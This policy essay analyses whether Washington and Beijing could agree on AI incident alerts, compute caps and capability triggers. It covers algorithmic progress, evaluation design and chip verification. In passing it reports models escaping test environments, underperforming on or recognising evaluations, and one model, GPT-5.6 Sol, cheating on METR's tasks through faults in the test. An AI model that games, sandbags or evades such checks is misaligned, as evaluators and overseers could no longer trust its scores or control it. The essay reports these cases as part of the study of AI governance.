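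A government that sends a warning admits a failure, and it may also reveal what its best model can do and invite spies to exploit the confusion. Staying silent also harms the government if the other side finds out. Suppose admitting an accident does 3 units of harm and being caught hiding one does 10. The government should then warn whenever the chance of discovery is above 30 percent. After the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986, Soviet officials said nothing for almost three days, until a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. An AI agent loose on Chinese computers would be similarly hard to hide, but an escape that ended inside an American laboratory would be easier to hide. Governments will therefore probably use the channel to report accidents that cross borders and say very little about near misses, though engineers could learn just as much from those.

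Chan proposes to deal with the problem of secrecy through "selective sharing". The two governments would start by sharing limited information about incidents, including cases that are already public, and share more over time. This is realistic, but discussing public cases is poor preparation for having to tell the other government something embarrassing in an emergency.

Warnings may also be wrong. For example, if American laboratories had 200 suspicious events a year, two of them dangerous, and their monitors flagged 95 percent of the dangerous events and 5 percent of the harmless ones, Washington would send about 12 alerts a year. Only about two would be real, and Beijing might stop taking the alerts seriously. It would help to mark each alert as "possible" or "confirmed" and to require the sender to withdraw a mistaken alert as soon as it discovers the error.

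A worse problem is that a government could launch a cyberattack and then use the channel to falsely blame a runaway model. Because such a lie is possible, its rival may disbelieve a true warning. The agreed first actions provide a partial check, because a government that really has lost control of a system should be willing to help block it. Logs also help, though the suspected government would supply them. A country could probably use the excuse once, but few people would believe it after a second incident that damaged the same rival.

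Other critics worry that governments will set up a channel instead of accepting limits. Trump's remarks in September support this worry, since he agreed to the alert system and resisted new guardrails at the same meeting. But the channel doesn't seem to have displaced a compute threshold or capability trigger, because neither was close to agreement. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at Brookings whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage. "The short answer is no," he replied, citing different views of the risks and a lack of data.

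The Cold War record also gives little support to the idea that agreements on communication displace limits on weapons. Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement in June 1963 and a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks later. The accidents agreement came out of the same negotiations that produced the missile limits of 1972. The two rivals managed to pursue both at once, though this doesn't prove that talking led to limits, because a general improvement in relations could explain both.

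### The trigger inside every alert rule

Officials would still have to decide when the duty to warn begins. AI agents ignore instructions every day, usually because they have misunderstood them, so officials would need to define when disobedience puts a system "outside its operators' control" and counts as an incident. For some cases, they would need tests of what the system could do next. An alert rule therefore contains its own trigger, which can closely resemble a capability trigger. In the code-breaking case, the only event was the discovery that a model could do something dangerous.

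The problem is milder for emergency procedures because mistakes do less harm. If a government sets an alert rule too low, a few officials spend an evening on a needless alert, whereas a capability trigger set too low may halt a company's best model for months. Negotiators can therefore accept a vaguer definition and err on the side of more warnings. Either government can also send an alert on its own judgement, without a joint verdict. But the same freedom lets a government decide that an awkward event doesn't qualify, as Moscow could in 1983.

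Washington and Beijing could narrow the gap by practising on public cases. Each government would review the same 20 published incidents, such as escapes from test environments and cyberattacks carried out by AI agents, and privately mark the ones it would want to hear about within hours. If they agreed on 17, they would have a workable definition for most purposes and three specific disagreements to negotiate. They would also have started collecting the data that Lewis found missing.

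## Does training compute still track danger?

A cap on training compute works only while dangerous models need more compute than the cap allows. Better algorithms and data keep lowering that requirement, and developers can also make a finished model more capable without another large training run. The dispute is over how quickly a fixed cap becomes less effective.

### How fast the requirement falls

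For some years the standard estimate was that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that figure in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) from 231 models released between 2012 and 2023, and MIRI used it when choosing its cap. The paper covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most estimates that include some of the later stages give a faster decline.

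In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of ability by combining their scores on 38 tests. To estimate how much ability extra compute adds, they compared models that one company had trained by the same method with different amounts of compute. They credited the rest of the improvement over time to better methods and data, and concluded that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. Only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data for this comparison. The estimates from the three families were fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold a year, and the full range runs from no fall to fiftyfold.

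Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method. Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft, took an index of ten tests and recorded the least compute anyone had used to reach each level on it between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell 16-fold each year for the median level, and nearly 60-fold in a weighted average. Results for single levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. After allowing for other evidence, Scher settled on twentyfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. One commenter called the method unreliable and warned that developers increasingly train models to do well on such tests, but still forecast that the compute needed for one particular score would fall nearly thirteenfold over the next year.

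*The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the figure at about tenfold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. Ho admits that the guess might change with "what I had for breakfast that morning". In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates and got only about 2.5-fold, but mainly wanted to know how fast finished models become cheaper to run, rather than how fast models become cheaper to train.

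Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Matching an ability that another developer has already demonstrated is easier than reaching a new one, because the follower knows it can be done and can learn from the first model. Scher measured how quickly followers catch up. That is the right measure for governments worried about cheap copies of a dangerous model, but it probably overstates how soon somebody could produce the first such model under a compute cap.

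### From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴

If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes C FLOP today will fit under a cap of K after this many years:

years = log(C ÷ K) ÷ log(r)

Suppose a dangerous ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the cap is 10²⁴, a hundredth as much. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, developers could reach the ability within the cap after log(100) ÷ log(3), or about 4.2 years. If it falls tenfold a year, they could do so after two years. The last column of the table shows when the ability would need only 10²² FLOP, the level below which developers need no approval under the MIRI draft.

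| Estimate | Yearly fall | Range given | Years to 10²⁴ | Years to 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Scher | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The cap's useful life starts when negotiators choose the number, so at tenfold a year, 18 months of talks would use up three-quarters of it before anyone signed.

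Two Chinese models show how quickly an ability that once took more training compute than a cap allows can be achieved below it. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B with roughly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above MIRI's limit. Seven and a half months later it released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Scher found to be more capable even though it took about a tenth as much compute, below the limit. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) traced the compute needed for a more modest ability, a score of 15 percent on a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. That score took about 10²³ FLOP at the start of 2023. By early 2025 a major developer had reached it with a fiftieth of that, an amount that would need no approval under the MIRI draft.

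A cap might lower these rates. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new methods. They found that the most important advance, a model design called the transformer, saves more compute the larger the training run. For small runs, they estimated that all the advances between 2012 and 2023 together reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 100, whereas the threefold-a-year study implies a factor of about 22,000. If much of the saving appears only in larger runs, a cap that stops runs from growing would also prevent some of the erosion. This is the best technical news for defenders of a cap, but it rests on a long extrapolation, because the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the scale the researchers wanted to explain. The experiments also did not test improvements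 in data or post-training.

The rates could also rise, because the permitted models might do AI research. In 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, progress accelerates without any extra chips or human researchers. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, since the data are weak and the model ignores the compute needed for experiments. Still, negotiators can't assume that progress will be no faster than it has been.

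### More ability from the same training run

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest evidence that a developer can improve its models without a larger training run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, by concentrating on post-training a smaller model. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4.5 by about as much as the best models usually improve in a year. An inspector who ranked the two by training compute would have worried more about GPT-4.5, the less capable model. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, so GPT-5 may have been an exception.

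China's DeepSeek-R1 is a similar case. DeepSeek made it by training its V3 model further to reason through problems, and in January 2025 R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. MIRI puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, most of which went into V3. Ten thousand H100s could do that much computation in 12 days. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which MIRI also considers near the frontier, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both models are above MIRI's cap, but a cap of 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ would have allowed them.

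Reasoning models also improve when they use more computation on each question, which a limit on training compute doesn't count. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as older designs trained with roughly ten times the compute. This shifts part of the cost to the user. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, costs more to run than the larger model it outperformed, because it writes much more before answering.

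Whether this matters for safety depends on how much computation a dangerous result takes at the time of use. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that if the amount is enormous, only large data centres could produce the result, and inspectors might already be watching those. Scher thinks the cost will rarely stop anyone, and cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

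In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, its "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Qwen3-30B-A3B also learned partly from a larger Qwen3 model. By the rule of thumb, Alibaba used about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train that teacher, so the MIRI draft would have banned the teacher but allowed the student.

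Distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies keep up with American ones. Epoch AI thinks it is less surprising that DeepSeek nearly caught up with OpenAI within months because methods are improving fast, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. But it adds that distillation doesn't fully explain how Chinese models are catching up with American ones.

A treaty could count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, but this would add very little. At two operations per parameter per token, DeepSeek-V3 could generate a trillion tokens with about 7 × 10²² FLOP. Counting the teacher's training would add far more, but a Chinese company using an American model over the internet usually doesn't know how much compute was used to train it, and neither do Chinese inspectors.

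Finally, a developer can run many copies of a model together. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. At four chips a copy, a 10,000-chip cluster could run 2,500 copies as soon as training ended, and they could divide up a large project. But Tadepalli argues that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than one outstanding researcher. Phil Trammell similarly writes in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well they can split up their work and combine the results. Extra copies are therefore most worrying for harmful tasks that are easy to divide, such as attacking thousands of computer networks at once.

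The MIRI draft restricts none of these uses of a permitted model. Its definition of restricted methods covers only those that change a model's parameters, so it leaves out prompting.

### Adjusting the limit

Defenders of a compute limit can cite a study of 809 models by Mertens and colleagues, which found that training compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Better methods mattered more for smaller models that matched older models' abilities with less compute. So a developer trying to be first to build a model with a new dangerous capability will probably still need a very large training run, which a cap can prevent. The study's data end in March 2025, though, before GPT-5. Defenders also have several ways to adjust the limit as methods improve.

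A treaty could lower its compute cap on a schedule. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10²² after three years to keep up. If it falls tenfold each year, the cap would have to drop to 10²¹. Under the MIRI draft, either government could block a lasting reduction that hurt its own companies. A treaty could instead lower the cap every year unless both governments agreed to leave it unchanged. They would still have to choose a rate, and estimates of the yearly fall range too widely, from 2.5-fold to 20-fold, to settle it.

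The more serious problem is that a falling cap eventually applies to home computers. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A fast gaming card running all year could perform about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A cap that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to that level in five and a half years if it shrank threefold a year, or in a little over two and a half if it shrank tenfold. The limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall as well. At the slower rate, it would drop from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

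One option is to cap post-training separately, as MIRI does with a limit of 10²³ FLOP. In most of the models Scher studied, post-training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training. A developer could therefore train a new model up to MIRI's training cap and still do the usual amount of post-training, so the separate limit would hardly affect new models.

Negotiators could lower the compute threshold without hurting most businesses. A company that trains a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of its own documents uses only about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²² FLOP would not affect it. But inspectors would have to find much smaller runs.

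Governments could restrict research into better AI methods. Barnett thinks they would probably need some such restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months. Under the MIRI draft, developers could use only techniques from an approved list in any run above 10²² FLOP, and governments would interview researchers to check that nobody was working on forbidden ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. They worry about sudden advances as well as steady ones, because the transformer alone cut the compute needed to about a seventh, equal to nearly two years of progress at threefold a year.

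Tadepalli's model suggests that even a mild restriction might help. At the central estimate, progress would stop being self-accelerating if each doubling of research effort improved efficiency about 6 percent less than it does now. At the top of the range, the improvement would have to shrink by about 60 percent.

This option would restrict freedom the most, since governments would be telling scientists what they may study. It would also deprive everyone of cheaper AI, because many of the same discoveries make models less expensive to run. Neither government would readily let foreigners question the staff of its classified programmes. And if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, rules aimed at human researchers would achieve much less.

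**The governments could limit chips instead of training runs.** Every use of AI needs hardware, so a limit on the number of chips restricts training, post-training, long reasoning and large teams of agents. It also restricts hospitals and banks, which use the same chips, so a strict limit would do far more economic damage than a cap on training, and a loose one would achieve little. A company with only 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than ten months, so the governments would still need a cap on training.

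Better training methods would also weaken a limit on chips, because the same chips would produce more capable models each year. Once someone had trained a dangerous model, preventing its use would require restricting even clusters of a few chips. Barnett therefore considers it much easier to stop someone from training such a model than to contain it afterwards.

### How long a fixed number lasts

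A fixed cap on training compute would slow AI progress even once the cap no longer tracked danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and cites a 2024 estimate that better algorithms contribute a further two- to sixfold. Fivefold growth is 2.3 doublings a year, and the algorithms add between 1 and 2.6 more. Freezing the size of the largest runs would therefore remove between 47 and 70 percent of the combined yearly doublings, or about 40 percent if algorithms contribute tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. The governments would gain time to work on safety, but better algorithms would still bring dangerous capabilities closer.

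A cap set at one-hundredth of the training compute a dangerous model needs would probably protect against loss of control for two to four years after negotiators chose it, or for one to two years if set at one-tenth. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would not protect against a model that becomes dangerous at 10²⁶. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and the permitted models may soon speed up research, so it is safer to plan for two years.

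A fixed compute threshold is much less useful against terrorists and criminals, because they don't need to be first and can wait until an ability is cheap or copy it from an existing model. Some of the relevant models are also small and specialised, so Joe Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general figure. A treaty aimed at biological weapons would need a similar separate threshold, along with controls on the models themselves.

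If Washington and Beijing choose a fixed compute threshold, they should set it to expire in about two years. They should also agree beforehand on what will replace it if they can't settle on a new one, because by then the country with the better training methods will have a reason to stall.

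## Can two rivals agree that a capability has been reached?

A capability trigger doesn't go out of date when training methods improve, but it takes effect only when someone finds that a model has the forbidden ability and both governments accept the finding. The governments would need to agree on a definition of the ability and a test for it, tolerate the same tester, and believe the result. American companies and the assessors they invite already disagree about such findings, even though they are on friendly terms.

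### How testers build an evaluation

Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm and what steps they would have to take. To attack a power grid, for example, someone has to find a flaw in its control software, write code that exploits the flaw and avoid detection long enough to use the code. The testers pick the steps where an AI model's help would matter most and turn them into tasks with scoring rules. Skilled people attempt the same tasks to show how hard the tasks are.

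Testers then give the model tools, a set amount of time and computing, and usually several attempts. They try to bring out everything it can do, because an attacker would do the same. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version alongside the ordinary one and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. After a test, the testers score the results, check the records for cheating and compare the score with the threshold. Models may recognise tests or underperform on them, so a low score can't prove that a model is harmless.

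Honest testers can also reach opposite verdicts by chance. Suppose the trigger is success on half of all tasks of a given kind, and a model's true success rate is 55 percent. An American and a Chinese institute each give it 50 fresh tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points, so each institute has roughly a one-in-five chance of scoring the model below the trigger, and the two would disagree about a third of the time. To measure the rate to within 5 points, each would need about 380 tasks. A treaty could treat scores near the line as undecided and require more testing, which is slower but avoids disputes over chance differences.

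### Three scores for one model

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a single scoring rule can matter. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which here means the length of task it completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden shortcuts, and METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same tools. The last column below uses the 35-hour trigger from the earlier example, in which the danger began at 100-hour tasks.

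| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval | Above 35 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range | Yes |

Both intervals include 35 hours, so neither of the first two rows would show whether the capability had been reached, even if the governments agreed on the rule. METR considered none of the figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. That judgement was sensible, but a Chinese official would have to accept an American organisation's opinion in place of a measurement.

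How a test is set up matters as much as how it is scored. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes running GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of puzzles after two changes. The model kept its earlier reasoning, and software condensed its history when that grew too long. The score roughly tripled, while the model produced about a sixth as much text. A developer usually knows the best settings for its own model, so foreign testers working without its help would probably underestimate the model, and under a treaty the developer would have a reason not to help. Scholefield and colleagues note that even rewording the instructions can change a score significantly, and they quote a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

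### Has AI learned to do AI research?

In October 2026, Epoch AI tried to measure whether a model could replace AI researchers (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It chose a training technique that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. It asked two models that had never seen the paper describing it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to come up with something comparable. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to do the whole job, from thinking of ideas to running experiments and deciding when to stop.

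Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part of the method that followed the rules, the figure fell to 15 percent. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments, which can make a useless method look better by chance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

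Epoch AI concluded that AI is far from automating AI research, and this evidence seems to support that. But a treaty would need a numerical trigger. If negotiators had set it at 25 percent of the human gain, Sol would have crossed it on the generous reading and stayed well below it on the strict one. Both readings are defensible, and a government that wanted a rival's model halted would choose the generous one.

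The test also went out of date within months. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the paper. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the published technique, so Owen and Bye attribute most of its success to memory. A government whose model passed a treaty test could use the same argument to avoid a halt, and the other side could hardly refute it without inspecting the training data. A government could easily afford the few million dollars needed to run 380 such tests, but finding 380 good discoveries that no model has been trained on would be much harder.

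Other tests of AI research give different answers because they define research differently. Anthropic had a team of AI agents work on the well-specified problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97 percent of the possible gain, compared with 23 percent for human researchers, according to Tokenfeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world*. The experiments used small models, and the best method had no effect on Anthropic's production model. A trigger worded as "outperforms human researchers on a research problem" would have halted a model whose discovery didn't work outside the experiment.

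Open-ended questions produce the opposite result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two trials in which agents tackled the central question of an unpublished paper and its authors graded the work. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. In experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect, no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the best runs combined ingredients similar to those in existing papers. Plenty of human research also recombines existing ideas, so negotiators would have to decide whether doing this skilfully counts as reaching the capability.

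Humans have to grade tasks that require judgement. METR added some of these tasks to its November 2026 update, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Under a treaty, the people deciding whether a design was useful would work for governments with a stake in the result.

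### Twice as fast, or not quite

The two governments could avoid some of these problems by asking how much AI speeds up research, regardless of who does it. Anthropic's threshold, for example, depends on whether capabilities are advancing twice as fast as they once did. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

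METR's own main analysis found that scores on a broad index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A threshold of exactly two therefore fell in the middle of the plausible range. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold.

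Anthropic declared the threshold met in November based on its forecasts, about three months after publicly denying that it had been met. A government in the same position could have kept training for those three months without lying.

The choice of measure would matter even more than the uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa points out that people can be much more productive while a company's models improve only twice as fast, because experiments still wait for training runs and many produce nothing useful. A speed-up trigger based on staff surveys would therefore take effect long before one based on how fast the models improve.

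### From test scores to real harm

A model can pass a test for a dangerous ability without being able to cause the harm in question. Answering hard biology questions, for example, is easier than guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a good test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous.

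A similar gap appears in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores.

Righetti proposes starting from evidence that would persuade policymakers and working backwards to a practical test. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a biological weapon with or without a model's help. A real trial would have to use a harmless substitute. Suppose 2 percent of volunteers could succeed unaided and 10 percent, the level in Karnofsky's example of a tripwire, could succeed with the model. Researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the volunteers also had the six months Karnofsky allowed, and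 capability doubled every four months, it would nearly triple before the trial ended. Such a trial could show whether a quicker test predicts real danger, but it would be too slow to serve as the treaty's routine test.

### Tests that rivals can't show each other

A detailed weapons test can teach the ability it is supposed to detect, because its questions and marking guide identify the difficult steps and give the right answers. Governments therefore keep such tests secret. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark of hacking ability to determine whether a system is a "covered frontier model". Officials worried that disclosing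 even the threshold could reveal something about American cyber operations. Because the threshold is secret, Beijing can't check whether a system has reached it.

Tests of whether a model can do AI research raise the same problem for commercial reasons. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Those developers include Chinese companies, so Anthropic would be especially reluctant to show all the evidence to a Chinese inspector.

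Reporting a true result reveals information even if the test stays secret. If Washington reported that an American model had met the trigger, Beijing would learn that the ability was achievable and that its own companies were behind. It might also learn which laboratory to spy on. This gives the leading country another reason to report late, besides avoiding the halt. The country behind has a reason to exaggerate what its rival's models can do, because the halt would apply to the rival. Each government would suspect, often correctly, that the other was delaying or exaggerating.

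Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks the two countries can still exchange some testing methods, though he accepts that testing for an ability can be close to learning how to build it. He would share techniques that improve safety far more than capability, such as one that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. If technical exchanges look too risky, officials can discuss their general approach instead. He thinks even this helps, because experts can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a danger. But he considers binding, enforceable agreements probably impossible for now, and discussing testing in general terms falls well short of agreeing on whether a particular model has reached a capability.

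### Who would run the test

Neither government has one body with both the knowledge to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap". In Washington, most of the expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Five leading companies voluntarily let CAISI evaluate their advanced models, but it can't block a release. CAISI has also been politically vulnerable. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations while the government carried out the executive order. The order lets national security agencies lead the classified tests, and it encourages but doesn't require developers to hand over models up to 30 days before release.

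China regulates AI services more extensively, and its internet regulator requires security assessments before public release, but it focuses mainly on online information. The China AI Safety and Development Association, often described as the counterpart to CAISI, is a network of institutions that does no testing itself, although several members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make joint work awkward. China does have an official list of AI dangers that covers weapons, hacking and loss of control and grades their severity. Negotiators could use it as a starting point for definitions.

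Access is already in dispute. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, and officials in Washington can easily read this as a request for American technology.

Outside assessors are a more promising option, at least in the United States. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have much the same access as its own staff. The company can't veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential material and ask for delays. These terms are better than the ones for METR's June evaluation, when OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

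METR has shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". That record might give METR some credibility in Beijing. But no Chinese organisation has comparable access, the companies choose their assessors, and METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic relied on records and interviews, without testing the unreleased models. A treaty would need assessors whom neither the companies nor either government alone could remove.

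Experts surveyed before any of this happened wanted much the same. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a project involving the University of Oxford, GovAI and the OECD, invited 379 specialists in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They strongly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected thresholds set by governments alone (−0.42).

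Respondents were less united on whether a capability threshold should be used to decide on a pause in development. The statement on this was the second most divisive in the survey, and 22 percent neither agreed nor disagreed with it. The definition may be part of the reason. The survey used "capability threshold" for a combination of abilities and safeguards, and "red line" for an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Respondents were more willing to support a pause at a red line. But the survey is weak evidence about what Beijing would accept, because two-thirds of respondents lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada, and the published breakdown has no separate figure for China.

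### Getting an answer both sides accept

The two governments could avoid much of the secrecy by jointly testing models on harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. For hacking, American and Chinese engineers could build a mock network together and see whether a model can break into it. For biology, they could choose a safe laboratory procedure that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. Each government would also privately run its secret test on its own models, to check that the harmless test ranks them in the same order. Developers might train their models to do well or badly on a known test, so the testers should draw tasks at random from a large pool. The hardest part would be agreeing on how dangerous a given score on the harmless test implies a model is, since neither side could show the other the secret results that justify its view.

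Alternatively, each government could test its own models by a shared method. Both could first run it on a publicly downloadable model and compare scores, which would expose differences in settings and marking before anything depended on them. This is probably the easiest arrangement to start, because neither government has to give foreigners access to its unreleased models. It can show that both institutes are competent, but a government could still dishonestly test last year's model and present it as its best.

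Nuclear inspectors have worked on how to confirm a result without revealing the secret behind it. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed instruments to check that a sealed container held plutonium from weapons. The electronics kept the measurements hidden and displayed only a green or red light. An AI version could run the agreed test inside a sealed computer and report only whether the model had passed. But the three parties never put their system into regular use, and with an AI version each side would face the same difficulty of making sure the other hadn't tampered with the machine.

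A technical panel could handle the judgements that no machine can make, such as whether Sol's figure should be 35 or 15 percent. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva and agreed within two months on a network of monitoring stations to detect nuclear tests. Within six months, new American data suggested that the network would miss more underground explosions than the scientists had thought, and Soviet negotiators objected to reopening the question. Evidence about AI changes much faster, so a panel would have to be permanent, with the authority to revise its own methods. It would also need a rule for deadlock, because a panel with equal numbers from each country could split along national lines whenever a halt was at stake.

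Finally, the governments could base the trigger on real-world events instead of test scores. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Both governments can count public disclosures without seeing anyone's model. They might still disagree about the cause, since a rise could partly reflect more people looking for vulnerabilities. An event trigger also takes effect even later than a test.

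An event trigger would also miss abilities that companies use only internally. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared public discoveries in several fields that August. Discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, but optimisations, probably the closest of the three to AI research, showed no dramatic change. In the same month, Anthropic's private data pointed to a factor of 1.97. METR cautioned that laboratories may be making discoveries they don't disclose. An event trigger is therefore much better suited to hacking, which leaves victims and repairs that outsiders can count, than to automated AI research.

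## Can a compute limit be verified?

Two governments that can't agree on what a model can do might still agree on how many chips are in a building, though the count only helps if inspectors know about the building. Within a few years, inspectors could probably enforce a high compute limit, but a low limit is much harder to enforce because a cluster small enough to hide could exceed it in about a day.

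Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever there is enough hardware to break an agreement, somebody must monitor it. Inspectors must then make sure that declared chips are not used for anything forbidden, that new chips go to declared sites, and that nobody held back a secret stock when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, but most of the measures in the eight proposals they reviewed concern declared chips.

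Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a government planning a violation will exploit whatever inspectors check least well. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites, 90 percent of diversions of new chips and 30 percent of hidden clusters. A careful violator would build a hidden cluster, so the chance of detection would be about 30 percent, and better cameras at the declared sites wouldn't raise it.

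### Watching the declared chips

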